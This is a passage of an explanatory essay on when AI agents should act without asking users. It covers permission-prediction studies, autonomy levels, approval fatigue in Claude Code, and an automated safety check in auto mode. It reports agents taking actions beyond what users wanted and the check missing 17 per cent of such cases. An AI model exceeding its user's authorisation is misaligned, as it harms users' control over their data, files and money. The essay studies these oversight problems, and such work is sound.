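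Wrongly allowing a request is also harder to undo than wrongly refusing one. A refused app may lose a feature until the user grants access, but nobody can take back released data. In one comparison, asking once wrongly released data in 10 per cent of decisions, compared with 4.2 per cent for an early version of the model. Participants knew that their answers had no effect on the phone, so they may have refused more often than if refusing had broken their apps.

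A simpler method is to sort people into a few privacy profiles. Researchers collect many people's choices, use software to group people who chose similarly, and match each new user to a group. Wijesekera and colleagues describe an assistant that used such profiles to recommend phone settings. This seems a sensible compromise because the system guesses, but the user gets ordinary settings they can read and change. For the half of participants who nearly always gave the same answer, two profiles might almost be enough.

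Wijesekera and colleagues object that these recommendations did not vary with the situation, and that the people who tested them were unusually concerned about privacy. An earlier study of profiles had also left out cases where someone refused a permission and later allowed it. Such changes are so common that leaving them out probably made people look easier to predict than they are.

An agent may need data that no phone permission menu lists, such as a child's name or a travel itinerary. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which about 200 Americans trained an imaginary assistant by deciding what it could share for tasks such as booking a flight. They could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that occasion only. The researchers then tried to predict these decisions with a language model, o3-mini, using each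 person's earlier answers and the likely choices of similar people.

The system matched people's decisions 85.1 per cent of the time. It allowed 15.2 per cent of the requests that people had refused and refused 14.8 per cent of those they had allowed. With no record of a person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9 per cent, slightly worse than the 69 per cent it would have scored by allowing every request. With decisions from one to four earlier tasks, its accuracy was 77.7 per cent.

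These figures cover only the "always" and "never" answers. Wu and colleagues excluded from the test the more than half of answers in which participants told the assistant to ask again next time. A system that predicted every "always" and "never" correctly would still need a way to determine when its user wanted to be asked.

When the system acted only on its most confident predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent, but it covered only about a quarter of the requests. In the ticket example, an agent with that accuracy should act without asking only if the harm from an error is less than about 2.6 times the benefit of a right decision. That accuracy might be good enough for sharing a playlist, but not for sharing a passport number.

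Newer models would probably do better than o3-mini, but people disagree most about some of the most sensitive data. Judging by the spread of answers, participants split almost evenly on account credentials, while about 98 per cent gave the same answer on their music history. Other people's choices are therefore a poor guide to some of the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

Participants also made mistakes. Some requests included data that the task didn't require, and when participants wrongly thought it was required, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time. A system that imitated them perfectly would do the same. An agent may well be better than its user at working out which data a booking requires, which is a different problem from predicting what the user would approve. The agent could then ask only about the data that the booking needs.

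### One slider for everything?

Many agents let people choose how much the agent does before it involves them. Karpathy called this control an "autonomy slider" in *Software Is Changing (Again)* (2025). *Autonomy Sliders* (andrewships) gives the example of the code editor Cursor, whose users can accept suggestions as they type, have the AI edit a passage, or let it change several files at once. The idea is much older than language models. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment.

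Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user plays.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the user calls on it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Turns to the user when it gets stuck or reaches a specified risk |
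| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision while the user watches |

They mainly argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice separate from its ability. The same agent, asked to research the economic effects of AI, could suggest search terms while the user does the work, or plan the whole project and check in occasionally. A highly capable agent can still ask before every step, and a simple one can run unsupervised if its task is narrow enough.

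A single slider applies one setting to actions with very different consequences. Someone may be happy for an agent to sort their photos unsupervised but not to delete any. If they set the slider for sorting, the agent can delete too freely, and if they set it for deleting, they have to approve every album. Under Horvitz's rule, the level should depend on the action as well as the user. The fourth level allows this if the user can choose which risks require approval and does more than click "yes" when the agent asks.

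### What happens when an agent keeps asking

Claude Code originally asked by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests according to an early figure from Anthropic, while Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. If 97 per cent of requests were harmless, a careful user would approve that many, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them.

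An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour the study would measure. Partway through each session, the study changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers rejected it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

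Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so people at work might be more careful. But the fall within a session suggests that frequent questions make people less careful. Tiredness may explain part of the fall, though users will also be tired if an agent asks them questions all day.

Inattention changes the sums in the ticket example, which assumed that asking always prevents an error. Let h be the share of wrong actions that the user catches when the agent asks. Acting unasked is then better if

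p > 1 − 0.2/(h(1 + c))

When the penalty for an error is 20 and the user catches every error, the threshold is about 99 per cent. It falls to 93 per cent if the user catches 13.6 per cent of errors, and to 81 per cent if the user catches 5 per cent. The threshold falls because questions that catch fewer errors are less often worth the interruption. The agent is no safer, so it needs some other protection, such as a firm limit or an automated check.

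Programmers who review AI-written code seem to change in a similar way over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten contributions from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second, and comments on the code became rarer and shorter.

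The agents may also have written better code over time, in which case approving more of it would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They found that approvals rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, which favours habituation but doesn't rule out better code as an explanation.

People who are tired of questions often write very broad rules. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed anything run through a general-purpose programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because an agent can write a Python program that does almost anything. These figures appear to be shares of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone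 who wrote a rule had given the agent almost unlimited permission. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval requests switched off.

Some users supervise an agent instead of approving each action. An earlier Anthropic study, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Supervision can work well for code, where a programmer can see an error and reverse it, but it works less well for a payment or an email, which is complete before anyone can step in.

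### Fewer questions and better ones

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. People tend to keep defaults, so this is a bigger step than adding an option, though people who had already set their own default in Claude Code could keep it. In auto mode, a second model compares the agent's riskier actions with what the user asked for. It allows most of them and blocks those that seem dangerous or unauthorized. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

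Auto mode also ignores the broadest permission rules users have written, though it doesn't delete them. Overriding a user's explicit setting would be hard to defend if it gave the agent more freedom, but here it only makes the agent more cautious, and users can switch to another mode with a keyboard shortcut.

In an early test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

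The questions an agent still asks should concern something the user has a view on. Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of requests to run a command but 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. Some of that difference arises because plans leave more room for disagreement, not because users read them more carefully. Still, a plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, and one good review of it may be worth more than fifty approvals of single commands. The Decoder reports that when Claude Code stopped on its own to ask something, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval.

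### Sorting the settings

Whether a preference belongs in a setting depends on how much harm an error would do, how long the preference stays the same, and how easily the user can state it. Xu and colleagues observe that preferences about tone and reasoning style are often stable across tasks, while preferences about particular subjects vary more with context. The table applies these criteria to an agent that runs errands and handles email.

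| Preference | Cost of an error | Stability | Ease of stating | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | High | Changes slowly | Easy, a number | Setting, and ask above it |
| Who may receive messages | High | Fairly stable | Easy, a list | Setting, and ask about new names |
| Access to sensitive data | High | Depends on the purpose | Partly | Refuse by default, and ask when a task needs it |
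| Permanent deletion | High | Depends on the file | Hard in advance | Ask, or move to a recoverable folder |
| Tone and length | Usually low | Fairly stable | Roughly | Infer, with a setting to override |
| Order of search results | Low | Varies | Hard | Infer |

Spending is the clearest case for a setting. Users know how much they can afford to lose, and an agent can only guess from past purchases. A spending limit doesn't have to specify what to buy, so the agent can still use what it has learned about the user's taste. Maes's haggling agent Kasbah divided the work between user and agent in much the same way. The limit has to cover the right quantity, though. With a limit of €50 per purchase and no daily total, an agent could buy forty things at €49 each and spend €1,960 without asking.

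Data access is harder to settle in advance because the right answer depends on the task. When Wu and colleagues' hypothetical assistant requested travel documents from online storage, participants chose "always" only 18 per cent of the time and "yes, but ask me next time" 56 per cent of the time. A rule against ever sharing a passport number would block an international booking, while a rule that always allowed it could expose the number to a site that only needs a name. Asking the user once per booking would avoid both errors and seems only a small burden.

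For style and ordering, a wrong guess does little harm and the user sees it immediately, so asking would often be more trouble than the error. The same preference can also belong in different rows depending on the context. A joking tone is harmless in a note to a friend but could hurt the user in a letter to a landlord, so the agent should show the user a draft of that letter even if it has matched their tone perfectly for months.

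An agent can also learn from behaviour when to be more careful, but it shouldn't relax a limit on that basis. If someone rejects three purchases over €30, the agent can start asking at €30, and the worst result is a few extra questions. If they approve twenty purchases just under €50, they may want a higher limit, be content with the current one, or have stopped reading the requests. The agent can suggest €60, but the user should make that change on the settings page rather than by approving another prompt.
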